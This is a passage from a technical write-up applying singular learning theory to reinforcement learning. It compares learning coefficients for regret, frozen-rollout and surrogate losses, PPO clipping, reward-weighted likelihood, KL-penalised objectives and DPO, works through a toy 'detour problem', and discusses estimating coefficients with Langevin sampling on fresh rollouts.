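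The two are still related by an inequality when $w^*$ is optimal and the environment is one where no rollout can beat the best expected return from its starting state. Every rollout that $w^*$ produces then has a shortfall of zero. If a candidate has probability $\delta$ of producing some rollout that $w^*$ never produces, its regret is at most $\delta$ times the largest shortfall $g_{\max}$. Its cloning loss is at least $-\log(1-\delta)$, which is at least $\delta$. So $G(w) \le g_{\max}\,L_{\text{clone}}(w)$, and by the comparison rule for learning coefficients, the regret coefficient is at most the cloning coefficient. For an optimal agent in such an environment, cloning on its own states therefore gives an upper bound on the regret coefficient without reward data. The argument fails for a suboptimal agent because its own rollouts do not all have zero shortfall.

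### When freezing does no harm

The same comparison rule shows when the value-gap loss can give a coefficient that is too high or too low. If $d_w(s) \le C\,d_{w'}(s)$ for every state and every candidate near an optimal $w^*$, regret is at most $C$ times the frozen loss, so the frozen coefficient is at least the regret's. If instead $d_{w'}(s) \le C\,d_w(s)$, the frozen coefficient is at most the regret's. When both conditions hold, the two are equal. In the detour problem, an exploring behaviour policy satisfies the first condition and gives a frozen coefficient of 2, while the optimal behaviour policy satisfies the second and gives 0.

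Both hold in any task with one-step episodes, where the policy has no influence on which states occur, and in the cheese gridworld of Elliott and colleagues. When the cheese appears at random in some fraction of episodes, all 14,520 arrangements of mouse and cheese are possible starting states, so each has a visiting frequency between two positive bounds whatever the policy does. The value-gap loss then has the same coefficient as regret at every optimal policy, whichever policy recorded the states. However, the bounds are far apart. At the main setting, with random placement in 60 per cent of episodes, the rarest arrangements appear about once in 24,000 rollouts, and a training batch holds 9,600, so a single stored batch would miss many of them.

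Importance weights make freezing harmless under a different condition, which is that the behaviour policy gives positive probability to every rollout the candidate can produce. The weight on each recorded shortfall is the ratio of the rollout's probability under the candidate to its probability under the behaviour policy. The environment's probabilities cancel, so computing the ratio requires only the two policies' action probabilities.

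In the detour problem only rollouts with an error have a shortfall. If $n$ stored rollouts contain $k$ errors, the weighted average is

$$G_n(w) = \frac{k}{n\,u_0^2|v_0|^2}\;u^2|v|^2,$$

which is regret multiplied by a random constant. As soon as one error occurs, the landscape has the right shape and $\lambda = 1/2$. If the behaviour policy explores but never errs, $k$ is always zero and so is the loss. The value-gap loss computed from the same rollouts would have coefficient 2, because it needs only the state, while the weighted loss needs the mistake itself. An optimal behaviour policy always has this defect, as none of its rollouts falls short, and the convergence proofs of Elliott and colleagues accordingly exclude behaviour policies with zero regret.

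Exact weights are also noisy. The gridworld's rollouts last 64 steps, so a candidate that makes every recorded action 10 per cent more likely gives that rollout a weight of about 450, and one that makes every action 10 per cent less likely gives it about 0.001. Elliott and colleagues' proof that global optima satisfy relative finite variance assumes a bound on these ratios, and the constant in the variance condition grows with that bound.

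The usual remedies for noisy weights change the loss, and so can change the learning coefficient. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) describes Shimodaira's remedy, which raises each weight to a power between 0 and 1. Applying a power of $1/2$ to the trajectory weights in the detour problem makes the loss proportional to $|u||v|$, the square root of regret. A tolerance of $\varepsilon$ on this loss is a tolerance of order $\varepsilon^2$ on regret, so the coefficient doubles to 1. Flattening the weights may well improve a trained predictor, but it changes the quantity that the learning coefficient is meant to measure.

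### The parallel with covariate shift

Statisticians know a version of this problem in supervised learning as covariate shift, where the distribution of inputs differs between training and test time but the relation between input and output stays the same. The stored states correspond to the training inputs, and the states a candidate would visit correspond to the test inputs. The parallel is imperfect because the test distribution in covariate shift is fixed, whereas the candidate's states change with the candidate.

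Without a shift between the training and test distributions, the expected generalisation error of a Bayesian learner approaches $\lambda/n$, where $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. Watanabe recalls this result of his in *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (2007). In *Asymptotic Bayesian Generalization Error when Training and Test Distributions are Different* (2007), Yamazaki, Kawanabe and colleagues established an upper bound on the error when the distributions differ. They found that lower-order terms, which can be ignored without a shift, are important when there is one.

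For example, suppose a model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ when the true output is noise of unit variance around zero. Let $x_1$ have unit spread in both training and testing, and let $x_2$ have spread $s$ in training but unit spread at test time. For any positive $s$, the training loss is a sum of two squares and $\lambda = 1$. The complexity part of the free energy is $\log n + \log s$ plus a constant, so $s$ affects only a term that does not grow with $n$. Yet the test error depends heavily on $s$. At $s = 0.1$, the posterior variance of $w_2$ is a hundred times its value at $s = 1$, and the expected test error is about $50/n$ instead of $1/n$. At $s = 0$, the coefficient falls to $1/2$, as it did for the data source that only produced $x_2 = 0$, and the test error does not go to zero as $n$ grows.

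An agent that rarely takes the detour is like a learner with small $s$. The coefficient of a frozen loss describes how many parameters the stored states constrain, and it may give very little information about how the candidate performs in states that the recordings barely cover.

### Surrogate losses and first-order agreement

The value-gap loss requires $Q^*$, which is known only for small problems. Policy optimisation algorithms use the behaviour policy's advantages instead. The advantage $A_{w'}(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following policy $w'$, minus the policy's average return from $s$. It is positive for actions better than the policy's average.

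The performance difference lemma expresses the change in return between two policies through these advantages. Without discounting, the advantage of a step is the expected reward plus the value of the next state, minus the value of the current one. Adding this up along a rollout of the candidate, every intermediate value cancels, and only the total return minus the starting value remains. Hence

$$R(w) - R(w') = \sum_s d_w(s)\sum_a \pi_w(a|s)\,A_{w'}(s,a).$$

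The formula is exact, but it contains the candidate's visits $d_w$. The surrogate objective replaces them with the recorded visits $d_{w'}$ and writes the sum over actions as an average over recorded ones:

$$S(w;w') = \sum_s d_{w'}(s)\sum_a \pi_{w'}(a|s)\,\frac{\pi_w(a|s)}{\pi_{w'}(a|s)}\,A_{w'}(s,a).$$

This is the ratio-times-advantage objective used in PPO and its predecessor, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy.

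*Deep Model-Based Reinforcement Learning via Estimated Uncertainty and Conservative Policy Optimization* (2019) states that the surrogate $S$ has the same value and the same gradient as the change in return at $w = w'$. Both values are zero there because a policy's average advantage over its own actions is zero in every state. The gradients match for the same reason. Differentiating the exact formula for the change in return gives one term from the change in state visits and another from the change in action probabilities. At $w'$, the first term is zero because it is multiplied by the average advantage, and the second is the gradient of $S$.

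First-order agreement gives no information about $\lambda$. A learning coefficient is defined only at a local minimum, where both gradients are zero anyway. The volume of near-optimal parameters depends on the second- and higher-order terms of the loss, which determine how it rises away from the minimum.

For an exploring policy $(u_0, v_0)$ in the detour problem, the start state contributes $|v_0|^2(u_0^2-u^2)$ to the surrogate and the second state contributes $u_0^2(|v_0|^2 - |v|^2)$. As a loss to be minimised, the surrogate is therefore

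$$-S(w;w_0) = |v_0|^2u^2 + u_0^2|v|^2 + \text{constant}.$$

Its gradient at $(u_0,v_0)$ equals that of $u^2|v|^2$, as the theorem requires. But at the origin it is a sum of five squares with $\lambda = 5/2$, five times the coefficient of regret.

The surrogate is linear in the candidate's action probabilities, so it is the tangent plane to the return in the space of policies. Regret is a product of two probabilities, and it differs from its tangent plane by $(u^2-u_0^2)(|v|^2-|v_0|^2)$. The detour problem is singular because one factor of this product can compensate for the other, and the tangent plane has no product term. The plane is also tangent to the return at the exploring policy, where the surrogate is accurate but has no minimum. The surrogate's minimum is at the origin, where it is no longer accurate.

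We could instead freeze the rollouts at the parameters whose complexity we want to measure. The table gives the resulting coefficients at three optimal policies.

| Loss, with rollouts from the policy itself | Never detours, would never err (the origin) | Never detours, would sometimes err | Sometimes detours, never errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| Value gap | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Cloning | 1/2 | 1/2 | 5/2 |
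| Surrogate | 0 | 1/2 | 2 |

The surrogate is right at two of the three policies. It beats the value-gap loss in the middle column because its advantages account for the agent's own future errors, so it penalizes a detour that would lead to mistakes. At the origin, the agent visits only the start state, where both actions have an advantage of zero. Regret rises there only if the agent becomes both more likely to take the detour and more likely to err, and a linear function cannot capture this interaction. The two sets of optimal policies cross at the origin, and singular learning theory was built to handle such points.

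### What clipping does

PPO modifies the surrogate so that an update gains nothing by moving an action's probability too far. With $\rho$ for the ratio $\pi_w/\pi_{w'}$ and $\epsilon$ for a chosen limit, it maximises the average of

$$\min\left(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\right),$$

where $\mathrm{clip}$ cuts $\rho$ off at the two ends of the interval. For an action with positive advantage, the objective stops growing once $\rho$ exceeds $1+\epsilon$. For one with negative advantage, it stops growing once $\rho$ falls below $1-\epsilon$.

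Suppose the behaviour policy in the detour problem takes the detour half the time and errs half the time, and let $\epsilon = 0.2$. The ratios for the detour and for stopping both stop affecting the clipped loss once $u^2$ falls below 0.4. The same holds in the second state for $|v|^2$, so the clipped loss is constant wherever $u^2$ and $|v|^2$ are both below 0.4. This region contains the origin, so $\lambda = 0$ at the origin. Every policy in the region minimises the clipped loss, including some with a regret of nearly 0.16, compared with 0.25 for the behaviour policy.

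The clipped loss can be constant on an open region without being constant everywhere. An analytic function cannot, so the clipped loss is not analytic and Watanabe's theorems do not cover it. Clipping has no effect very close to the behaviour policy, where every ratio is near 1. It matters at the distances an optimiser covers in several passes over a batch, or a sampler covers when exploring the neighbourhood of a trained model.

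Hu and colleagues use another objective with the same gradient at the behaviour policy. Their attribution method works within one training round and needs a measure of return that they can evaluate without new rollouts. They take the policy at the start of the round as a reference and average $\log\pi_w(a|s)\,A(s,a)$ over the states and actions in that round's buffer, which also serves as a fixed validation set. To compute a record's influence, they take the inner product between the gradient of this average and the gradient of the record's own PPO loss at each optimisation step that used the record, then sum over those steps.

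The method uses only gradients close to the reference policy, which suits a first-order approximation. Removing the records with the most harmful scores reduced the number of samples needed and raised returns, on tasks ranging from small control problems to language-model fine-tuning. But the logarithm makes the objective unusable as a landscape for $\lambda$. In the detour problem, as the probability of the detour approaches zero, its logarithm goes to minus infinity. Multiplying by the negative advantage turns this into an unbounded gain, so the corresponding loss has no minimum. The plain surrogate, the clipped surrogate and the logarithmic target have the same gradient at the behaviour policy that detours and errs half the time, but their coefficients at the origin are $5/2$, 0 and undefined, respectively.

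### Surrogate and true return in trained agents

In *A Closer Look at Deep Policy Gradients*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) compared the surrogate with the true reward for small networks trained with PPO and TRPO to control simulated robots. At several stages of training, they moved the parameters along the update direction and a random direction and plotted both, estimating the true reward from a million state-action pairs at each point.

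Early in training, the surrogate and reward landscapes roughly agreed. Later, with the usual 2,000 or so samples per update, directions that raised the surrogate often lowered the reward. With several orders of magnitude more samples, TRPO's surrogate followed the reward much more closely, but PPO's update still consistently lowered the reward. Sampling noise may therefore explain much of the mismatch in TRPO, but it cannot explain all of it in PPO. These are old experiments on policies with two hidden layers of 64 units, and two-dimensional slices do not measure a volume exponent. They do show that the surrogate can rise while the reward falls within a single update, where an estimate of $\lambda$ would still need the surrogate to be accurate.

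*Cliff Diving* (2022) plotted the undiscounted return itself to avoid the problem that Nota and Thomas had identified. Elliott and colleagues cite its plots for their cliffs and plateaus. Near a cliff, a tangent plane approximates the return poorly after even a short step.

Practical surrogates also depend on estimated advantages, which can be badly wrong. In one robot task studied by Ilyas and colleagues, the network's estimates of state values were off by about 50 per cent. Hu and colleagues examined the records that most harmed learning in FrozenLake, a small grid game, and compared the records' estimated advantages with estimates from many fresh rollouts. A significant proportion had the wrong sign, and the errors were large.

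An error that is the same for every action in a state only adds a constant to the unclipped surrogate, because the ratios average to 1 under the behaviour policy. An error that reverses the ranking of actions is more serious. If the estimates in the second state of the detour problem favour mistakes, the term $u_0^2|v|^2$ changes sign and the origin is no longer a minimum of the surrogate, so the best policy has no local learning coefficient to estimate.

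## Reward-weighted likelihoods and other fixed targets

Freezing the rollouts fixes the data but ties the loss to the policy that generated them. We can instead choose a target distribution over trajectories that describes the behaviour training should end with, and measure how far the candidate's distribution $q_w$ is from it. The target does not depend on $w$, so this distance is a fixed function of $w$.

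The usual target starts from a reference policy, such as a language model before fine-tuning. Let $p_0(\tau)$ be the probability that this policy produces the trajectory $\tau$, and multiply it by an exponential of the return:

$$p^*(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p_0(\tau)\,e^{r(\tau)/\alpha}.$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. The temperature $\alpha$ sets how strongly the return affects the target. At a high temperature the target is close to the reference, and at a low temperature almost all of the target's mass lies on the best trajectories that the reference can produce.

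### Control as inference

The formula comes from work that treats choosing good actions as a problem in probability. *General duality between optimal control and estimation* (Todorov, 2008) links the control of a system to the estimation of its hidden state by relating exponentiated costs to probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) gives the version that reinforcement learning researchers usually cite. It gives each step a binary variable that marks the step as optimal with probability $e^{r}$, where $r \le 0$ is the step's reward. Conditioning on every step being optimal multiplies a trajectory's probability by the exponential of its total reward. The result is $p^*$ with $\alpha = 1$ and a reference policy that picks actions uniformly at random.

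Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, apply the idea to language models. The pretrained model is the prior, the factor $e^{r/\alpha}$ is the evidence, and $p^*$ is the posterior. They start from the problem that maximising expected reward alone drives a model to put all its probability on the highest-scoring responses, even when the reward is exactly right. Developers usually prevent this by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the reference. The penalised objective turns out to be a distance from $p^*$. Substituting the definition of $p^*$ into the Kullback–Leibler divergence gives

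$$\mathrm{KL}(q_w\|p^*) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim q_w}\left[\log\frac{q_w(\tau)}{p_0(\tau)} - \frac{r(\tau)}{\alpha} + \log Z\right] = \mathrm{KL}(q_w\|p_0) - \frac{R(w)}{\alpha} + \log Z.$$

Multiplying by $\alpha$ and rearranging,

$$R(w) - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(q_w\|p_0) = \alpha\log Z - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(q_w\|p^*).$$

Since $\log Z$ does not depend on $w$, a candidate maximises the penalised reward on the left exactly when it minimises its divergence from $p^*$. The excess losses of the two objectives differ only by a positive constant factor, so they have the same learning coefficient. With a uniform reference, the penalty becomes a bonus for randomness, and the left side is the objective of maximum entropy reinforcement learning.

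A trained model has this coefficient only if training reached a minimum of the penalised objective. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that using an explicit penalty often differs little in practice from stopping training once the model has moved a set distance from the reference. The choice matters for $\lambda$, because a model whose training stopped early may not be at a minimum of any penalised objective.

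### Reward-weighted likelihood

The divergence above averages over the candidate's own rollouts, so computing it for a new $w$ takes new data or importance weights. Swapping the two arguments removes this problem:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|q_w) = \text{constant} - \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p^*}\left[\log q_w(\tau)\right] = \text{constant} - \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_0}\left[e^{r(\tau)/\alpha}\log q_w(\tau)\right].$$

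This is the forward divergence, and $\mathrm{KL}(q_w\|p^*)$ is the reverse one. The last expression shows that we can fit the candidate by rolling out the reference policy once, weighting each trajectory by $e^{r/\alpha}$, and maximizing the weighted likelihood. As with importance weights, the environment's probabilities drop out. This weighted likelihood loss is the one used in reward-weighted regression, a method due to Peters and Schaal.

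We can also get an unweighted dataset by keeping each reference rollout with probability $e^{(r-r_{\max})/\alpha}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible return. The kept rollouts are independent samples from $p^*$, and the loss on them is an ordinary negative log-likelihood. If the model is analytic and can represent $p^*$, Watanabe's free energy formula applies without extension. Weighting every rollout instead wastes less data but gives only a generalised posterior. Relative finite variance still holds for the weighted loss, with a constant proportional to the largest normalised weight $e^{r/\alpha}/Z$.

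Korbak and colleagues point to generative distributional control, a fine-tuning method that minimises the forward divergence and gets results comparable to penalised reinforcement learning. They conclude that the penalised method works because it matches a distribution, and that maximising reward is incidental.

### When both directions give the same coefficient

Let $t = q_w(\tau)/p^*(\tau)$ be the ratio of the two probabilities for a trajectory. Then

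$$\mathrm{KL}(p^*\|q_w) = \mathbb{E}_{p^*}\left[t - 1 - \log t\right], \qquad \mathrm{KL}(q_w\|p^*) = \mathbb{E}_{p^*}\left[t\log t - t + 1\right].$$

The extra terms average to zero because both sets of probabilities sum to 1. Each function in brackets is zero at $t=1$ and has zero slope there. Their second derivatives are $1/t^2$ and $1/t$. If all the ratios lie between $1/M$ and $M$, these derivatives differ by a factor of at most $M$, so the functions and their averages do too. Each divergence is therefore at most $M$ times the other, and they have the same $\lambda$ by the comparison rule for learning coefficients.

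Suppose the model represents $p^*$ exactly at $w^*$ and there are finitely many trajectories. Then all the ratios equal 1 at $w^*$ and stay close to 1 in a small enough ball around it, provided that $p^*$ gives positive probability to every trajectory that a nearby candidate can produce. The detour problem, in which the agent takes a detour with probability $u^2$ and then makes an error with probability $|v|^2$ that lowers its return by 1, shows why we need this condition. If the reference policy never takes the detour, neither does the target. The forward divergence is then $-\log(1-u^2)$, with $\lambda = 1/2$. The reverse divergence is infinite at every $u \neq 0$, so its near-optimal region has zero volume and its exponent is undefined.

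The ball can be very small when rollouts are long. If a candidate makes every token of a 1,000-token response 0.1 per cent more likely, the ratio for that response is about 2.7. If the increase is 1 per cent, the ratio is about 21,000. The two exponents are still equal, but estimates made over a wider neighbourhood can differ between the two directions.

### Targets that no policy can reach

When the environment is random, tilting the trajectories by their returns also tilts the probabilities of the environment's outcomes. Suppose a safe action always returns 1, while a risky one returns 3 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise. The reference policy picks each half the time, and $\alpha = 0.5$. The target gives the winning gamble a weight of $0.1\,e^{6}$, about 40, against $e^{2}$, about 7.4, for the safe action. So 85 per cent of the target's trajectories involve the gamble, and most of these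 win, which no policy can achieve. Maximizing the reward-weighted likelihood matches the target's action frequencies, so the resulting policy gambles 85 per cent of the time, for an expected return of about 0.41. The reverse divergence compares average returns, and the policy that minimizes it gambles 20 per cent of the time, for about 0.86.

Levine explains that exact inference amounts to assuming that the agent has some control over the dynamics. He removes this optimism by holding the environment's probabilities at their true values and minimising the reverse divergence over policies alone. In the gambling problem, both directions of the divergence have $\lambda = 1/2$, but at different policies. Neither policy minimises the loss for the other direction, so at most one of the two coefficients exists at a given trained agent.

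Text generation avoids this difficulty because the environment only appends the chosen token, so any distribution over responses to a prompt is a product of next-token probabilities. The network may still be unable to represent the target distribution, as Korbak and colleagues acknowledge, and then even the values of $\lambda$ for the forward and reverse divergences can differ. With three possible responses, for example, a one-parameter model can trace a closed curve around $p^*$ along which the forward divergence is constant. The forward coefficient is then 0, but the reverse divergence generally varies along the curve and has $\lambda = 1/2$ at an ordinary minimum. Relative finite variance is also no longer guaranteed when the network cannot represent the target.

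### Exponentials on trajectories and on parameters

Elliott and colleagues' generalised posterior for regret also contains an exponential of a cost, which they trace to the same work by Todorov and Levine. Their exponential acts on parameters, multiplying the prior density of $w$ by $e^{-n\beta G_n(w)}$, where $n$ is the number of rollouts, $G_n$ is the estimated regret and $\beta$ is a constant. In $p^*$ the exponential acts on trajectories, and $1/\alpha$ stays the same as we collect more data, whereas their exponent grows with $n$. More data lets us estimate $p^*$ more precisely, but doesn't make it any better as a policy.

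The simplest example has one state and two actions that both return 1. The parameter $w$ is the probability of the first action. Every policy is optimal, so regret is zero everywhere, $\lambda = 0$, and the posterior built on regret equals the prior. The fixed target multiplies the probabilities of both actions by the same factor $e^{1/\alpha}$, so after normalization it equals the reference. If the reference chooses each action half the time, both divergences are close to $2(w-\tfrac12)^2$ near $w = \tfrac12$, and $\lambda = 1/2$. After 10,000 samples from $p^*$, a Bayesian learner with a smooth prior estimates $w$ to within about 0.005, even though $w$ has no effect on the return.

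In the detour problem, suppose the reference takes the detour half the time and errs on half of its detours, and $\alpha = 1$. Of the three possible rollouts, the one with an error has a lower weight than the others, which are weighted equally. The target takes the detour with probability 0.41 and errs there with probability 0.27, so it is an interior policy, with a regret of about 0.11. Near it, the divergence is a positive quadratic function of the changes in $u^2$ and $|v|^2$. Since $u$ and $v$ are both nonzero, the two probabilities constrain one direction each, and the other three directions only rotate $v$. So $\lambda = 1$, while the coefficient for regret is $1/2$ at the origin and 2 where the agent sometimes takes the detour and never errs.

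The value is 1 for any temperature above zero and any reference that takes each action with nonzero probability. It would also be 1 if we rewarded errors instead of penalising them. The reward determines the target, and $\lambda$ then counts the parameters needed to reproduce that behaviour, just as it does when a model clones a frozen policy. A high coefficient therefore need not mean that the task is hard, since the reference may have complicated behaviour that the reward doesn't change.

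The two exponentials can appear together. Elliott and colleagues show that their general framework reduces to Watanabe's original setting when the loss is $\mathrm{KL}(p_{w^*}\|p_w)$, the divergence from a distribution that the model can represent. Setting $p_{w^*} = p^*$ gives reward-weighted likelihood, where one exponential defines the data and the other weights the parameters. Only the weighting of parameters is learning from data. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) makes a related complaint, finding a clear shortcoming in Levine's framing and proposing a modified version as a principled treatment of the statistical problem.

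### Lowering the temperature

Levine notes that the solution approaches that of ordinary reinforcement learning as the temperature $\alpha$ goes to zero. In the same limit, $\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(q_w\|p^*)$ converges to regret, as long as the reference can produce optimal behaviour. The learning coefficient, however, jumps at the limit. With the reference above, $\lambda$ is 1 at every positive temperature, and the target approaches a policy that detours a third of the time and never errs. At that limiting policy, the forward divergence is the cloning loss, with $\lambda = 5/2$, while regret has $\lambda = 2$.

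At low temperatures the exponent depends on the tolerance. In this example $\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(q_w\|p^*)$ differs from regret by at most about $1.1\alpha$. If we tolerate a loss much larger than $\alpha$, the near-optimal volume over the whole parameter space shrinks with exponent $1/2$, as it does for regret. At tolerances below $\alpha$, the penalty singles out one detour probability, and the exponent is about $5/2$. It falls to 1 only when the tolerance is small enough to distinguish the target's error rate from zero. At $\alpha = 0.01$ that rate is about $4\times10^{-44}$, so the mathematically correct value of 1 has no practical meaning.

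The same thing happens with samples from the target. At $\alpha = 0.1$, an error occurs about once in 66,000 target rollouts, so a learner with 1,000 rollouts will almost certainly see no errors, and its data will be consistent with $\lambda = 5/2$.

### Recomputing the weights

A practical weakness of the fixed target is that all its data come from the reference policy. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to produce a particular film quotation, rewarding only the exact string. A model that produced the quotation about 3.5 per cent of the time before training learned the task after a plateau of 40 steps, while one that produced it about 0.5 per cent of the time never did.

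Clay and colleagues trained with online reinforcement learning, but the sampling problem is worse for a single frozen batch. With a prior probability of 0.5 per cent, a reward of 1 and $\alpha = 0.1$, the quotation makes up 99 per cent of $p^*$, but a batch of 100 reference rollouts has a 61 per cent chance of not containing it. If it is missing, all the weights are equal, and fitting the model to the batch just clones the reference. An estimate of $\lambda$ from that batch would describe the reference model's behaviour, regardless of the reward.

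Iterated reward-weighted regression collects a new batch from the updated policy and recomputes the weights in each round. If every fit is exact, the target after $k$ rounds is proportional to $p_0(\tau)\,e^{kr(\tau)/\alpha}$, as if the temperature had fallen to $\alpha/k$. In the detour problem, the error probability falls from 0.5 to 0.27, 0.12 and 0.05 over three rounds. Each round has a well-defined loss with $\lambda = 1$ at its own target, but the policy that minimises one round's loss does not minimise the next round's.

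The process stops when reweighting changes nothing, which happens if all the policy's rollouts have the same return. Such a policy is performatively stable, but it may still earn low returns. For example, an agent that always takes the detour and always errs earns 0 on every rollout, so the weights are equal and reweighting leaves the agent unchanged. At any stable policy, the reward-weighted loss is a multiple of the cloning loss, so converged reward-weighted regression gives the same local learning coefficient as freezing the final policy and cloning it.

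### Preference optimisation on a fixed dataset

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) also has a fixed source of data, but the data are comparisons. Each example consists of two responses to the same prompt and a record of which one a person preferred. The Bradley–Terry model says that a person prefers $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$ with probability $\sigma(r(\tau_1) - r(\tau_2))$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Solving the definition of $p^*$ for the reward gives $r(\tau) = \alpha\log\frac{p^*(\tau)}{p_0(\tau)} + \alpha\log Z$. If we put the candidate in the place of $p^*$, the unknown $Z$ cancels in the difference, and the loss for a preferred response $\tau^+$ and a rejected one $\tau^-$ is

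$$-\log\sigma\left(\alpha\log\frac{q_w(\tau^+)}{p_0(\tau^+)} - \alpha\log\frac{q_w(\tau^-)}{p_0(\tau^-)}\right).$$

This is ordinary classification, with a pair of responses as the input and the preference as the label. The data don't depend on the candidate and the loss is a negative log-likelihood, so the coefficient is the usual supervised one. The only remaining questions are those that arise for any classifier, such as whether the model can represent the true preference probabilities.

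The pairs in the dataset determine what $\lambda$ measures. In the detour problem, suppose people compare rollouts according to the Bradley–Terry model, with the return as the reward and $\alpha = 1$. If the dataset includes all three kinds of comparison, they determine both probabilities, and $\lambda = 1$, as for the fixed target. If people compare only stopping with a failed detour, the data constrain a single combination of $u$ and $v$, and $\lambda = 1/2$. Comparing only flawless with failed detours also gives $1/2$, but the data constrain only $|v|$. If people always reject the failed detour in those comparisons, the minimum moves to $v = 0$, which a softmax network can never reach, and $\lambda = 2$.

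Online methods instead fit a reward model to the same comparisons, then train the policy by reinforcement learning on that model's scores. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, an anonymous submission to ICLR 2026, proves that the online and offline routes have the same optimal policies if optimisation is exact and the reward models can express exactly the same functions as the policies' log-probabilities. With a reference policy, the proof also requires that the policy class contain the unrestricted optima.

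Objectives with the same optima can have different coefficients. When the detour problem's preference data compares only stopping and failed detours, the offline loss has $\lambda = 1/2$ at its interior minima. The online route first selects one of the equally good reward models. That model scores every rollout, even the flawless detour missing from the comparisons, so it defines a complete target distribution. The policy then has $\lambda = 1$ at the same parameters. The extra $1/2$ comes from the arbitrary choice of reward model, not from the preferences.

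In practice the trained policies differ too. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* compared the routes on summarisation with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, using the DPO loss for both. For the online version, the researchers sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the current policy, ranked them with a reward model and trained on the best and worst. GPT-4o preferred the offline policy's summaries to human-written ones in 49.7 per cent of comparisons and the online policy's in 56.1 per cent, with both policies trained from the same starting point. The paper attributes the gap mainly to reward models being simpler to learn than policies. Learning coefficients could help to test this, because the reward model and the offline policy are both classifiers fitted to the same fixed pairs. The online policy can't be compared in the same way, since its training pairs come from whichever policy generated the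 summaries.

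## Estimating the coefficient when every sampling step needs new rollouts

Computing $\lambda$ exactly is infeasible for a large network, so researchers estimate it by sampling parameters near the trained ones and measuring how much the loss increases. In supervised learning, one stored dataset is enough for this, but measuring regret requires new rollouts for each sampled policy.

### From volume to an average loss

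Suppose the near-optimal volume is $V(\varepsilon) = c\,\varepsilon^\lambda$, and we draw parameters with probability proportional to $e^{-tK(w)}$ for some large constant $t$. The amount of volume at excess loss $\varepsilon$ is proportional to $\varepsilon^{\lambda-1}$, so the average of $tK$ is

$$\frac{\int_0^\infty t\varepsilon\;\varepsilon^{\lambda-1}e^{-t\varepsilon}\,d\varepsilon}{\int_0^\infty \varepsilon^{\lambda-1}e^{-t\varepsilon}\,d\varepsilon} = \frac{\Gamma(\lambda+1)}{\Gamma(\lambda)} = \lambda.$$

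The mean excess loss times $t$ is therefore the learning coefficient, and we never need to measure a volume. Lau and colleagues build their estimator on this fact. They take $t = n\beta$, where $n$ is the size of the dataset and $\beta = 1/\log n$, and sample from

$$p(w) \propto \exp\left(-n\beta L_n(w) - \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}|w-w^*|^2\right).$$

The Gaussian factor replaces the small ball around $w^*$, and its strength $1/\sigma^2$ is called the localisation. The estimate is $n\beta$ times the average of $L_n(w) - L_n(w^*)$ over the samples.

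The samples come from stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which starts at $w^*$ and takes small gradient steps with a little random noise added. Computing each minibatch gradient also gives the minibatch loss, which Lau and colleagues reuse in the average. They compared their estimates with the known coefficients of deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply by matrices. The estimates were accurate even for the largest networks they tried, and also when gradient descent had found $w^*$ on the same data.

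### One step of the reinforcement learning chain

Elliott and colleagues put regret in place of the loss. Step $j$ of their chain begins with the current parameters $w_{j-1}$ playing $b$ new episodes $\tau_1,\dots,\tau_b$. The chain then moves to

$$w_j = w_{j-1} + \frac{\eta}{2}\left(-\frac{n\beta}{b}\sum_{i=1}^b g(\tau_i)\,\nabla\log q_{w_{j-1}}(\tau_i) + \frac{w^*-w_{j-1}}{\sigma^2}\right) + \sqrt{\eta}\,\xi_j,$$

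where $\eta$ is the step size, $g(\tau)$ is the episode's shortfall and $\xi_j$ is a standard Gaussian vector. The sum is a REINFORCE gradient, the next term pulls the parameters back towards $w^*$, and the last is the random kick. The estimate discards an initial burn-in period and averages over the rest of the chain:

$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\left(\text{average of } G_n(w_j) - G_n(w^*)\right),$$

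with $G_n$ the regret measured from rollouts. In the experiments, Elliott and colleagues used a preconditioned version, which rescales the step for each parameter according to the size of its recent gradients.

### A posterior without a dataset

The supervised chain reuses $n$ fixed examples, so it samples from a posterior that depends on which examples those were. The chain above never sees the same batch twice. Its gradient averages to $\nabla G$, the gradient of the true regret, and so its target is

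$$p(w) \propto \exp\left(-n\beta\,G(w) - \frac{1}{2\sigma^2}|w-w^*|^2\right).$$

Physicists call this an annealed posterior. It contains no data, and $n$ and $\beta$ appear only as a product. Since the typical excess regret is $\lambda/(n\beta)$, this product sets the scale of regret at which the chain explores the landscape. It no longer measures how much data the learner has seen. Elliott and colleagues use $n\beta = 1000$. Under the supervised convention $\beta = 1/\log n$, that would correspond to a dataset of about 9,100 rollouts, although the chain uses far more.

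The annealed posterior has no sampling noise, but it isn't the posterior of any learner with a finite set of rollouts. Elliott and colleagues prove that the two kinds of posterior give the same $\lambda$ in the limit, under the conditions of their free energy theorem.

### Fresh rollouts or reweighted ones

The chain could store one large batch of rollouts from $w^*$ and reweight it for each new $w$ instead of sampling fresh rollouts. Elliott and colleagues note that the gradients computed in these two ways have the same expected value but different higher moments. They chose fresh sampling because it typically has lower variance.

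The reason is that the weight of a rollout is a product of one ratio per step. The ratio averages 1 under the stored policy, so its second moment measures its spread. If $w^*$ chooses between two actions with equal probability and the candidate shifts this to 55 and 45 per cent, the second moment is $0.55^2/0.5 + 0.45^2/0.5 = 1.01$. If every step is like this, the second moments multiply:

- over 64 steps, $1.01^{64} \approx 1.9$
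- over 1,000 steps, $1.01^{1000} \approx 21{,}000$

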